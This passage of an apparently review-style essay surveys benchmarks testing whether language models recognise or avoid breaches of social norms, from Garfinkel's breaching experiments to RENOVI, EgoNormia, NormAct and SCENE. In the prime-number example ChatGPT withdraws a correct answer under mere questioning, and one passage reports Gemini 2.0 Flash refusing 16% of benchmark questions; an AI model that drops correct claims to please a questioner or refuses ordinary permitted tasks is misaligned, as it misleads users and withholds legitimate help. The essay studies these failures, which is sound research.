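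Garfinkel seems to have wanted these breakdowns, because they showed how much the earlier exchanges had depended on a cooperative user, though he never explained his aims in detail. The trials probably stopped for lack of funding. The crashes don't show that LYRIC recognised a breach. A person who got only "Uh" and "Um" from a friend would ask whether the friend was all right, whereas LYRIC produced stock phrases until it stopped.

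On one printout, Garfinkel distinguished "docile texts" from a text that someone encounters for the "first linear time through". A docile text is a finished transcript that a reader can inspect at leisure, whereas a participant in a conversation has to deal with each remark as it arrives. Most tests of breaches in dialogue give the model a finished transcript.

### Thanks, requests and goodbyes in Chinese

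*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests and is built around Chinese norms. People wrote 512 of its 9,258 dialogues, and ChatGPT generated the other 8,746. The norms fall into seven categories, including requests, criticism, thanks and leave-taking. Models must detect violations, estimate whether each would have a high or low impact on the relationship, write a better version of the offending remark, and explain why the new version is better.

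Fifteen people who knew Chinese culture well wrote the human dialogues after passing an exam. Each writer was given a place, a topic, a relationship between the speakers and the norms to include. The writers then labelled the violations in their own dialogues. About one remark in seven violates a norm. Two other people checked the labels. Agreement on whether a remark was a violation had a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They did not fully agree on 19% of the human dialogues and 37% of a sample of ChatGPT's, and a chief annotator settled those.

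Zhan and colleagues scored detection by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged remarks that really are violations, with recall *R*, the share of violations that the model flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

BERT-zh, a small model trained on Chinese text, reached an F1 of 59% on violations after further training on human dialogues. Adding ChatGPT's dialogues raised this to 70%, with 71% precision and 68% recall. If the precision and recall are for violations, about 29% of the remarks it flagged were acceptable, and it missed about 32% of the violations.

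ChatYuan, a Chinese language model not trained on the dataset, scored only 43%. GPT-3.5-turbo did much better, but Zhan and colleagues still considered it far from good. It scored 46% at identifying which category of norm a remark belonged to, compared with 61% for the best of the small trained models.

ChatGPT did much better when the violation had already been found. The researchers had it rewrite 100 offending remarks from the human dialogues and explain what was wrong with each. Six judges assessed its answers mixed in with human ones. They found that ChatGPT's rewrites resolved the problem in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for people, and that its explanations were correct in 90%, compared with 95%. Similarly, the models tested in NORMAD were far better at applying a rule of etiquette they had been given than at coming up with the rule themselves.

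The comparison is rough because the two tasks have different scales and the models are old. The test also provides little context, a limit that newer models would not remove. Its detection task uses a single remark, and its impact task adds only the two remarks before it. A breach often depends on what came earlier, as Tom's question about the projector did, and a remark that is polite on its own can be the wrong reply. The writers also worked from a list of norms, so the dialogues are unlikely to contain breaches of the kind Garfinkel staged, which no list of politeness rules includes.

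### Is it a breach to be vague?

The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed a more general set of expectations in 1975. He argued that people in a conversation assume they are all cooperating, and he described this cooperation in four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the situation requires (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). These maxims are closer to background expectancies than rules about thanking are, because children learn the maxims without being taught.

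Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, turned the maxims into instructions for GPT-4. In their test, a person and a GPT-4 agent share a simple map of coloured doors, keys and gems. The person wants a gem and tells the agent what to do. An instruction violates quantity if it leaves out an essential detail, and quality if it mentions a key that doesn't exist. It violates relation if it has nothing to do with the task ("Can you dance?"), and manner if it could refer to either of two identical doors. Of the 55 instructions, 20 were clear and 35 contained one of these violations.

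Two versions of the agent received the same map, goal and 14 worked examples. One version also received the maxims and had to name the one the instruction violated, if any, before answering. Its examples did the same. If a detail was missing, this version had to work out what the person meant and carry out the task. For other violations, it had to ask the person.

The agent with the maxims got 95.3% of the actions right, and the other agent got 74.7%. For example, a person whose gem lay behind two red doors asked for "the red keys". The agent with the maxims noted that the number was missing, worked out from the map that he needed two, and brought two. The other agent brought one. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from naming the violation, because the agent with the maxims also had definitions of them and advice on when to ask. The exact figures also call for caution because the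 first author scored all the answers.

The agent caught all 35 violations but also wrongly reported a missing detail in three of the 20 clear instructions, a false-alarm rate of 15%. These false alarms may have done little harm, because the agent responded to missing details by inferring them. If it had asked the person instead, it would have been demanding clarification of an already clear remark, as Garfinkel's students did.

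Garfinkel would also have questioned some of the labels. Saad and colleagues say that "Can you grab that notebook?" violates the maxim of quantity because it leaves the listener to work out which notebook, although she would easily see that it was the red one on the desk. Garfinkel thought that speakers are entitled to such vagueness. In his exercises, the breach was the demand for more detail, so a test based on his work would count the request as normal and "Which notebook do you mean?" as the breach. The request might not violate Grice's own maxim either, since it gives as much information as the listener needs.

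People also break maxims on purpose to imply something. If Daniel's sister asks how the family dinner went and he replies that the potatoes were nice, he gives less information than she asked for, and she understands that the rest went badly. Grice called such an implied meaning an implicature. Daniel's sister has no reason to object to his reply, and a model that flagged it as a failure to answer would have noticed the broken maxim but missed what he meant.

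Some models report violations in nearly everything they judge. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) compared people's judgements of whether utterances violated assumptions based on the maxims with those of an evaluator built on GPT-3.5-turbo. People reported the fewest violations for the baseline utterances, whereas the evaluator almost always reported a violation. For most kinds of utterance, both reported violations of manner most often and of quantity second, though the researchers suggest this may reflect how they split the maxims into separate questions. The evaluator would have scored very well on a test made up only of violations, as would LLaMA2-70B, which found an offence in every neutral story about the school reunion.

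A fairer design pairs an utterance that violates a maxim with one that follows it. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, based such a benchmark on a 1996 study of children. They used it to test small models trained on less than 100 million tokens, which is meant to be closer to the amount of text a child encounters. These models did better than ones trained on less than 10 million tokens, but worse than children and a large model trained on 3 trillion tokens. More text seems to help, although children evidently need far less of it. The result doesn't show how a leading model of 2026 would do on violations inside a long conversation.

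### When the assistant is the one who breaches

An assistant can also break a norm itself or encourage a user to break one. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took norms from NORMAD and wrote 40 prompts for each. The prompts varied in what the user wanted, how the norm came into the situation and whether they named the country. Some prompts were unrelated to the norm and served as controls. They collected one response to each prompt from Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May and June 2025.

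Two LLM judges assessed each exchange. The first read the prompt and a list of norms, and picked out the relevant ones. The second read the assistant's response and decided whether it violated any of them. They assessed norms between people separately from norms for the assistant's own conduct towards the user. In the Egyptian example, an assistant that advised the guest to finish the food on his plate would be encouraging a breach between people. An assistant that brought up the user's politics or wealth uninvited could be committing a breach itself, because, according to the dataset, Canadians regard these as private.

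| Model | Encouraged a breach between people: country not named | The same: country named | Breached a norm towards the user: country not named | The same: country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country clearly reduced the rate only for Gemini's advice about conduct between people. That is odd if the models knew the local norms and only needed to be told where the user was. But the figures for prompts that don't name the country are difficult to interpret. Finishing the plate is reasonable advice in much of the world, so if nothing in a prompt points to Egypt, it is unclear what the assistant should have recognised.

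The larger uncertainty is about the judges. If the first judge overlooks a relevant norm, the second cannot find a violation of it, and the assistant's score will be too good. If the first picks out norms that do not apply, the score may be too harsh. Cheng and colleagues describe the application as a demonstration and say someone still needs to check the judges against human experts. Until then, the table shows only how often one model flagged another's answers, and a GPT-3.5 evaluator that flagged nearly everything is a reason to treat such figures with caution. The gap between Gemini and Claude is large enough that it probably reflects some real difference in their responses, but the rates themselves could be quite inaccurate.

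The second judge was also told to report a violation between people only if the assistant encouraged, validated or justified it. An assistant could therefore pass even if it missed a user's breach and did what the user asked. The test measures whether assistants endorse breaches, but provides little evidence of whether they notice them.

### The violin and the bottle

People usually get a chance to fix a misunderstanding in conversation. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in detail, call this repair and divide it into the remark that caused the trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and the solution. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) sets out the usual types. The listener may signal the trouble by asking what the speaker meant. Or the listener may answer without noticing the misunderstanding, and the speaker recognises it from the answer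 and corrects it. This is called third-position repair because the correction comes in the third turn.

People start a repair, such as asking what somebody meant, about every 1.4 minutes on average, according to a survey of twelve languages cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). Asking is therefore normal, but it becomes a breach when the listener obviously understood already.

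Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, tested how ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, handled trouble of this kind. They told it that they had dropped a violin on a bottle and "it broke", which could refer to either object. ChatGPT answered as if the violin had broken, without asking which object they meant. They then tried several versions of their next message to see how it would respond.

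When told that the bottle broke, not the violin, ChatGPT apologised for misunderstanding and gave a correct account. When the reply mentioned pieces of glass without correcting anything, it switched to advice about broken glass and never acknowledged that it had been talking about a violin. When the reply said that "the other thing" broke and left pieces of glass, it apologised again but said that somebody had dropped a bottle, although in the original message the violin fell and the bottle was underneath it.

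Pütz and Esposito conclude that ChatGPT could take part in repair without grasping what the repair was about. The user finds the trouble and supplies the missing information, and the program reuses the user's words in a suitable reply. Garfinkel said something similar about ELIZA, although ChatGPT produces its replies very differently. They regard ChatGPT's correct answer in the first case as accidental, because it no longer gave that answer after a small change of wording.

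That conclusion is too strong for so few examples. ChatGPT did identify the bottle in every version, even when the researchers called it only "the other thing", though the mention of glass made this easy. Its error about what fell could be a careless paraphrase of the kind people also produce. To tell whether ChatGPT succeeded by chance, the researchers would have needed many similar accidents, several answers to each, and people doing the same task. The case does show that an apology for a misunderstanding is poor evidence that a model has identified what it misunderstood, since ChatGPT apologised in much the same terms whether its new account was right or wrong.

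Their prime number example shows this more clearly. They asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is prime. It is, but ChatGPT said no and offered as proof that 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. Asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and gave the right answer. Asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to the wrong answer. The second question was an accidental control, because there was no longer a mistake to correct. If the researchers had stopped after the first question, they could have reported that ChatGPT recognised its error from a gentle hint.

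A model that backs down whenever somebody questions it will always seem to respond well to criticism. A test of repair should therefore also question correct and acceptable remarks, and count how often the model withdraws them. The test also needs this check when several people hint at their disapproval at once, which *SCENE* examines in group chats.

Pütz and Esposito also gave ChatGPT the heights of "Mandy" and two other people, then asked about "Mandi". ChatGPT assumed a spelling mistake and answered. When they described "Zara" and asked about "Sara", it said it had no information about Sara. In each case the second name could reasonably be read as a misspelling or as a different person, but ChatGPT never asked which was meant. Garfinkel pointed out that people also let such ambiguities pass, though normally because they expect the meaning to become clear later. *Limits of ChatGPT's conversational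 pragmatics in a Turing test* assessed ChatGPT's own side of conversations by Grice's principle of cooperation, and also found limits in how well ChatGPT took account of the whole setting described in a prompt.

### A clarification breach as a test item

Nobody appears to have published a controlled version of Garfinkel's clarification exercise on a current model. The nearest work studies the people who use the models. In *Large language models in everyday life*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024) call the spread of these models possibly the greatest natural experiment in human sense-making since Garfinkel's. They examine records of conversations to find out how users come to treat chatbots as knowledgeable. This continues Garfinkel's work on ELIZA, but it does not show how a model responds when a person stages a breach.

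Such a test would not be hard to build. The following invented example has the same structure as Garfinkel's flat-tyre exchange, which may be in a model's training data.

Nadia arrives ten minutes late to meet her old friend Owen for coffee. She says, "Sorry, my bus was late." Owen asks, "Late in what sense?"

In the control item, Nadia phones the bus company to claim a refund. She tells Owen, who handles the claims, that her bus was late, and he asks, "Late in what sense?" The company pays only if a bus reaches its destination late, so he needs to know whether hers did. Because the words are the same in both versions, a model that objects to Owen's question in the café and accepts it on the phone must have used the relationship and the purpose of the conversation.

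A second control keeps the café and the friendship but has Owen ask, "Was it the 38 again?" Without this control, a model could pass by objecting to anything Owen says in the café.

The tester gives the model one version at a time and asks it to write Nadia's next line, without mentioning norms or asking whether anything is odd. The tester collects 20 answers to each version. People who don't know which version each answer came from then mark whether Nadia's line treats the question as strange. Surprise, irritation, a joke and "Are you all right?" would all count.

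Suppose that 14 of the 20 café answers treat "Late in what sense?" as strange, and 2 of the 20 phone answers do. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate would be 70% − 10% = 60 percentage points. If the counts were 19 and 18, the model would have more hits but a difference of only 5 points, because it would treat the question as strange in both settings. Counts of 1 and 0 would also give 5 points, because the model would nearly always have Nadia answer her friend literally, explaining that the bus had come after the time on the timetable. The tester would also need people to write Nadia's line for comparison, since some of them would presumably let the question pass or take it as a joke.

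One item proves little, so a test would need dozens, with different friends, topics and reasons for asking. It should also let some conversations continue, because a reaction can be delayed, as it was with the student's fiancée in Garfinkel's exercise. A person may well forgive "Late in what sense?" once but not "What do you mean by 'bus'?" straight after.

### What a patient answer hides

Staging the breach against the assistant directly would look more like Garfinkel's own procedure, but the assistant may not treat it as a breach. Suppose a user asks when the last bus leaves, the assistant says 11:40, and the user asks, "What do you mean by 'leaves'?" Most assistants would probably explain politely that this is when the bus departs from the stop.

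The tester would learn very little from that reply. Training rewards patient and helpful answers, so an assistant might answer politely whether or not anything in its processing marked the question as odd. In Garfinkel's exercises, people's irritation showed that they had recognised a breach, but assistant training suppresses such reactions.

How much a polite reply tells us depends on a ratio:

P(polite reply | breach registered) ÷ P(polite reply | breach missed)

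Suppose, using invented numbers, that people reply politely 99% of the time when they miss a breach and only 20% of the time when they register it. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 0.2. If we initially thought a person was equally likely to have registered or missed the breach, a polite reply should lower our estimate that she registered it from 50% to 17%. An assistant might reply politely 99% of the time when it misses a breach and 95% of the time when it registers it. The ratio is then 0.96, and a polite reply lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49%.

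There are ways round this, though each has its difficulties. The tester can ask the assistant afterwards whether the user's question was unusual. But asking suggests that it was, so she has to ask the same after ordinary questions and count the false alarms. She can have the model write lines for a character such as Nadia, who has no duty to be helpful. This shows whether the model can produce a suitable human reaction, but what affects its replies as an assistant may be different. She can also compare polite replies. If the assistant reliably adds an offer to rephrase after the strange question, but not after a sensible request for clarification, the breach has changed its output even though its tone is the same.

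The tester could also measure the model before its assistant training, when it only predicts text, by comparing the probability it gives to "Late in what sense?" in the café and on the phone. A much lower probability in the café would show that the model has learned where such a question is unusual. However, an unlikely question is not necessarily improper, and NormBank's label "unexpected" has the same problem.

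The user may also not have committed a breach at all. The friends and spouses in Garfinkel's experiments had years of shared experience to rely on. An assistant usually has none with the person typing, and people do not hold machines to all the expectations they have of one another. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* reports a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people started repairs less often through a text interface than face to face, and less often still when they knew that a program had generated the words. Garfinkel had proposed a similar comparison in 1966, varying whether users believed that their partner was a person or a machine. Someone who asks an assistant what "leaves" means may also be learning English, in which case a patient explanation is the right answer.

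## Can models recognise a breach in pictures, video and physical tasks?

A written account of Daniel's dinner mentions the phone because the writer thought it mattered. A photograph of the same dinner would also show the curtains, the cutlery and the dog, and the phone might be half hidden behind a water jug. A model working from the photograph has to pick out the few facts that bear on how Daniel should behave, which the writer has already done in the written account. Researchers can get some idea of how hard this step is by giving a model the same situation in words and in pictures.

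### Thirty stories and thirty comic strips

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, made this comparison with five multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. They chose five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o wrote six short stories about each norm and turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. In two of the six stories, a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character breaks the norm and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who failed to object.

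The models answered eight questions about each story. Two were about what the norm was and whom it applied to, and the other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a violation at the beginning. The test therefore measures whether models recognise a breach when asked about it.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
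| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. By design, "no" should be the right answer to 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about each norm, so a program that always said no would get 69% of them right. The text can also state an answer directly. In one story, Emma drops her cup in a bin and James offers "a meaningful gesture of praise". One of the questions is whether anyone praises the person who followed the norm. In the comic strip, a model has to recognise the praise from a facial expression or a hand gesture. Strips that included praise were among the hardest for the models.

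Some of the drop from text to pictures may be the fault of the drawings. Chowdhury and colleagues had to edit a handful of strips to make them coherent, and suspected that others did not show the offer of a seat clearly. But people seem to have managed. Two outside volunteers each checked the strips for one norm, and each agreed with the official answers on 46 of 48 questions. (Two of the researchers had set those answers.)

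The models did worst on the stories about bystanders who scold. These stories involve a metanorm, an expectation about how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. Median accuracy on them was 75% across text and pictures, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations and 90.6% for stories in which the character behaved well. Adults explicitly teach all five norms, so this test has the same limitation as the school curriculum questions.

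### A friend stuck in the mud

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asks 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of real videos filmed by people wearing cameras. The model watches a clip and chooses what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. Stepping straight in to help would be risky and moving away would be unkind, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

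The norms fall into seven categories: safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordinating with others, and making one's intentions clear. In many of the clips, two of these conflict, as safety and cooperation do in the mud example.

GPT-4o wrote the wrong options by changing some of the circumstances in a description of the clip and proposing an action that would suit the changed situation. Suppose the clip shows somebody walking a dog beside a road. The right action is to keep the dog on a lead. The wrong ones might be to carry it, which would suit a small dog in a muddy field, or to let it lead the way, which would suit a guide dog. Since every option is sensible in some situation, a model should have to look at the scene to choose between them.

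The model must then choose the best justification for its action, and the main score counts only questions where both the action and the justification are right. People scored 92.4%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues also tested some models with the question alone, or with a description that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote from the video.

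| Model | Question only | With a written description | With frames from the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | not reported | 53.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not reported |

The gap between people and models is large, but the selection of questions probably widened it. The researchers revised or rejected any question on which two annotators disagreed about the best action, so the people taking the test faced few questions that divide opinion. All the annotators were in the United States. The models' scores also depended on how the researchers ran the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3% when they pasted the frames into one image but only 32.3% when they gave it the video. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused to answer 16% of the questions, and each refusal counted as a mistake.

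To find out why models failed, the researchers read the reasoning that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 100 of the tasks. They attributed fewer than a quarter of the errors to perception and more than 70% to faulty reasoning about norms. Most often, the model misjudged which actions made sense in the situation. Misjudging which of two norms should take priority accounted for a larger share of the better model's errors than of the other model's, and an even larger share of people's errors.

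Some errors are hard to place under either heading. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. It had presumably detected the people and their posture but misunderstood what they were doing, so it applied a norm from the gym. That is a failure of the background expectancies Garfinkel described. Errors are also hard to classify because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

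*EgoGapBench* (2026) found a more specific weakness in a pilot experiment with 543 of the EgoNormia questions. It added an answer option describing something that happens in the clip. GPT-4o chose that option 35% of the time, and its accuracy was 42.4%. When the added option came from a different video, GPT-4o chose it only 10.1% of the time, and its accuracy was 57.5%. The effect on Gemini was larger: its accuracy was 32.4% with the option from the same clip and 62.6% with the one from a different video. The models evidently tended to pick what somebody was already doing over what the wearer ought to do next. If they did the same in a scene where other people were misbehaving, they might recommend joining in, though the pilot did not test that.

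These models are all from 2025 or earlier. *NoRA* (2026) has since tested twelve vision-language models, many of them newer, on a related task that uses about five seconds of first-person video.

### Which spatula?

A robot that helps in a kitchen has to act on its reading of the situation. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a dataset that tests one small part of this, whether a model can work out which object somebody means. The scenes are physical, but the models receive them as text.

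In one item, a robot is assisting with cooking and a person says, "hand me the spatula". There are seven objects within reach, and three of them are spatulas:

- a dirty one on the counter that anybody may use
- a clean one on the counter that belongs to the speaker
- a dirty one in the sink that also belongs to the speaker

The request fits all three, but people expect to cook with clean tools, so the speaker almost certainly wants the second. If the task were washing up, the same request would mean one of the two dirty spatulas, and the robot would need some further reason to prefer one, or a chance to ask. SNIC does not allow questions, because the researchers wanted to see what a model could infer from the scene alone.

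They wrote 120 scenarios and had 210 people say which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most, and used templates to turn these into 9,000 items covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57.0% of the items when given only the description, and the models averaged 44.2%. Adding a formal description of the scene in computer code made little difference on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. When the researchers also listed the norms, GPT-4.1 reached 99.6% and the average rose to 70.5%. As with NORMAD's etiquette stories, the models often failed to supply a norm that they could apply once it was given to them.

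Part of the improvement may instead arise because the list contains the rules the researchers used to decide the answers, and so tells the model how they meant the ambiguous requests to be read. People often disagreed about how to read them. Even on the 51 scenarios the researchers kept, the published figures imply that only about half of people's responses named just the expected object, while another third named it along with others. GPT-4.1's 57.0% can't be compared directly with these figures, because the models had to choose one object, but it would be a mistake to assume that people would score close to 100%.

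The models' inconsistency is better evidence of a weakness. Adding the code didn't change the situation, but it cut the smaller Llama-3 model's accuracy from 33.7% to 12.0% and raised the smaller Granite model's from 27.5% to 46.7%. Abrams and colleagues also found that models that did well at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to do badly when they had to deal with a hazard, such as broken glass, before a dirty object. A preference based on whether things are clean or dirty could produce both results, making a model appear to know the norm about cooking tools but not the one about hazards.

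### Across the road to the bin

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues had models plan whole sequences of actions in a simulated town. In one scenario, the model receives a first-person view of a street, a second image that labels the objects, and the instruction "Please go to the trash bin across the road." The model can reach the bin by walking straight over the road or by using a marked crossing. Only using the crossing follows the norm, which the instruction doesn't mention.

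The researchers gave each plan two scores, both either 0 or 1. The goal score is 1 if the agent reaches the bin, and the norm score is 1 if it uses the crossing and stays off the rest of the road. They also reported joint success, the average of

goal score × norm score

which counts only plans that achieve both. With the goal score alone, an agent that walked out into the traffic would get full marks. The norm score alone would have the opposite fault in some of the other tasks. In one, a thirsty visitor in a friend's house must not take a drink without asking, and an agent that does nothing at all complies perfectly.

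This happened in another task, where the agent is lost and has to ask for directions. Some of the people nearby are talking to each other. When the researchers told the models not to interrupt, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. So in half of the trials, the agent avoided interrupting anyone but apparently never asked for directions either.

The 550 scenarios cover eleven tasks, with 50 for each. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted all of them without any hint, then with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and finally with the rule itself.

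| | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no hint | 67.4% | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| All tasks, broad reminder | – | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| All tasks, rule stated | – | 63.8% | 50.6% |
| Road crossing, no hint | – | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| Road crossing, broad reminder | – | 42.7% | 24.7% |
| Road crossing, rule stated | – | 38.7% | 29.3% |

Without a hint, the agents reached the goal by breaking the norm in 47% of all trials. The researchers conclude that models can often comply when prompted but don't reliably do so on their own. Their conclusion is convincing for the task where a friend asks the agent to help find his ball, which is in somebody's bedroom. Without a hint, 0.7% of plans respected the room's privacy. Once the rule was stated, 71.3% did.

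Ignorance of the rule can't explain most of the models' failures to use the road crossing, because reminding them to use it hardly changed how often they did. They may have had trouble locating the crossing or planning a route over it with the actions available.

In a third task, the agent is hungry and wants to eat some bread, and it complies with the norm only if it also washes the bowl. None of the plans included this step without a hint. But a trial ends as soon as the model decides that the task is complete, so the test can't detect an agent that would have washed the bowl later. *NormAct* has no human scores, so we don't know how many people given the same instruction would have planned to wash the bowl.

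### What a description gives away

The researchers then kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied the help it received. One kind of help was a human-written sentence that described the relevant part of the scene without stating the norm. For the road, the sentence described a zebra crossing visible between the agent and its destination.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
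|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Written description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The crossing was already visible to Gemini 3 Pro, but describing it in words helped almost as much as stating the rule. The general norms, which nobody had checked for relevance, hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is identifying which parts of a scene matter. That fits the EgoNormia finding that perception caused relatively few errors, because a model can detect a zebra crossing without using it to decide where to walk.

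However, mentioning a crossing also suggests that it matters. If a stranger tells you there is a zebra crossing on your way to the bin, you will assume the remark is relevant, as Grice's maxims predict, and take it as advice. Some of the descriptions contained more open hints, and the one for the bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in. So the 45-point rise in compliance measures how much it helps to have a description by somebody who knows which norm is at stake. Most written vignettes also provide this help.

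The EgoNormia descriptions are closer to neutral, because the instructions for writing them covered the setting, the people and their activity but did not mention the answer options. GPT-4o gained only about three points from these descriptions, compared with 22 from the video frames. But o3-mini gained more than 26 points from the descriptions, so they must have contained much of what a stronger reasoner needed. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so this comparison is rough. A cleaner test would give Gemini 3 Pro descriptions of the *NormAct* scenes written by people who had not been told the norm.

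Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, NormPredictor, to look at the scene and write the hint. Its hints raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. But they trained it on 1,100 images of the same eleven tasks, and compliance was still 36.7% when it received only the goal and no picture. It had probably learned, in part, which norm goes with which task.

### Avoiding a breach without recognising it

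Only the comic strips test whether a model can tell that somebody has broken a norm. EgoNormia, SNIC and *NormAct* test whether it avoids a breach when choosing an action from a list, an object from a set, or a series of steps, respectively. Success at recognising breaches doesn't guarantee success at avoiding them, or vice versa. For example, an agent may use the crossing only because it lies on the shortest route, and would then fail to notice anything wrong when somebody else ran across the road.

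An agent may also recognise a norm and break it anyway. *NormAct* scores only the actions, but the researchers had GPT-4o-mini classify the failures. Without a hint, 47.3% of all trials failed because the model had apparently not inferred the norm, and 6.8% because it had given up the goal to follow the norm, or the reverse. With the rule stated, the figures were 12.5% and 21.9%. These labels are approximate. One researcher, who could see GPT-4o-mini's labels, checked 120 of them and agreed with 81%.

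An agent can also comply without recognising a norm by copying others, for example by joining the back of a queue because everyone else does. *NormGym* (2026), which includes a check for copying, has agents infer an unfamiliar norm while carrying out a task among other agents. Joint success requires both completing the task and following the norm. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, but this figure doesn't measure whether it followed the norms. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it what the norm was.

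To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only imitating the other agents, the researchers took eight norms it had handled perfectly and gave all the surrounding agents an extra habit that was unrelated to the norm and that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never identified the habit as the norm, so it was doing more than imitating, at least for norms it had already mastered. The check did not cover the norms it had found difficult, where it might have been more likely to copy the others.

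## Do models notice an unwritten norm when nobody mentions norms?

*NormGym* prompts the model at every step to write down its guess at the norm, so the prompt reveals that a norm exists. In May 2026, Mateusz Jacniacki and Maksymilian Bilski of the company Humalike published *SCENE*, which tests whether models notice a norm in a group chat without being asked about one.

### A chat group with a hidden norm

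In one episode, friends planning a trip answer factual questions in a few words, such as "18th-20th works for me". The test's designers built this habit into the situation as a hidden norm, without telling the model, Llama 3.3-70B, which plays a member of the group called Silas. When Elara asks whether the kitchen in their cabin has a real oven, Silas replies that it has a full-size oven and a large fridge, so she should have plenty of space. This breaks the norm, and the other members have instructions to mark such a breach with emoji, such as a skull or an eye-roll. Silas carries on in the same style and offers to create a shared document for game suggestions.

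Each episode combines an event (exam results, a bug report, a joke that goes too far), one of 14 norms, something that prompts the model to act, and one of six kinds of sanction. The members may react with emoji, make an oblique remark, name the breach directly, mock the offender by imitating his wording, change the subject, or carry on as if he had said nothing. In some episodes, another member also breaks the norm and receives a sanction before the model first speaks. (The researchers count 21,952 valid combinations, but multiplying out their own lists gives only 15,288, so the published description must contain a mistake.)

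Google's Gemini 3 Flash first writes the setting and the members' public descriptions without being given the norm, so that they cannot reveal it. In a second pass, it adds the norm and private instructions for the three or four other members. It then plays those members, who follow the norm and penalise breaches but never state the norm. The model under test sees only the setting, the descriptions and the chat. It is instructed to respond as it naturally would and to keep its messages short and consistent with the channel. Each time another member does something, the model under test can send a message, add a reaction or do nothing. The chat lasts at most eight turns.

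The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models. Gemini 3 Flash then read each finished chat, this time as an LLM judge with access to the norm, and labelled every demonstration of the norm and every breach, sanction and repair.

### Repair after a sanction

A repair here is any move in which the model apologises, takes something back, changes its tone or otherwise backs down. For each episode, the researchers define

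repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three turns ÷ all sanctions

although they report the results as percentages of episodes that contained a sanction.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
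| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Mistral Medium 3.1 appears only after a sanction. According to the published sample sizes, the group sanctioned Claude in 547 of its 1,000 episodes and Mistral in 573. Since more than 99% of episodes with a breach also contained a sanction, the two models must have broken the norm in nearly the same number of episodes, so there is no sign that Claude was much better at avoiding a first breach. Some of those breaches are excusable, because a model may have to act after a single message, before anyone has shown it how the group behaves.

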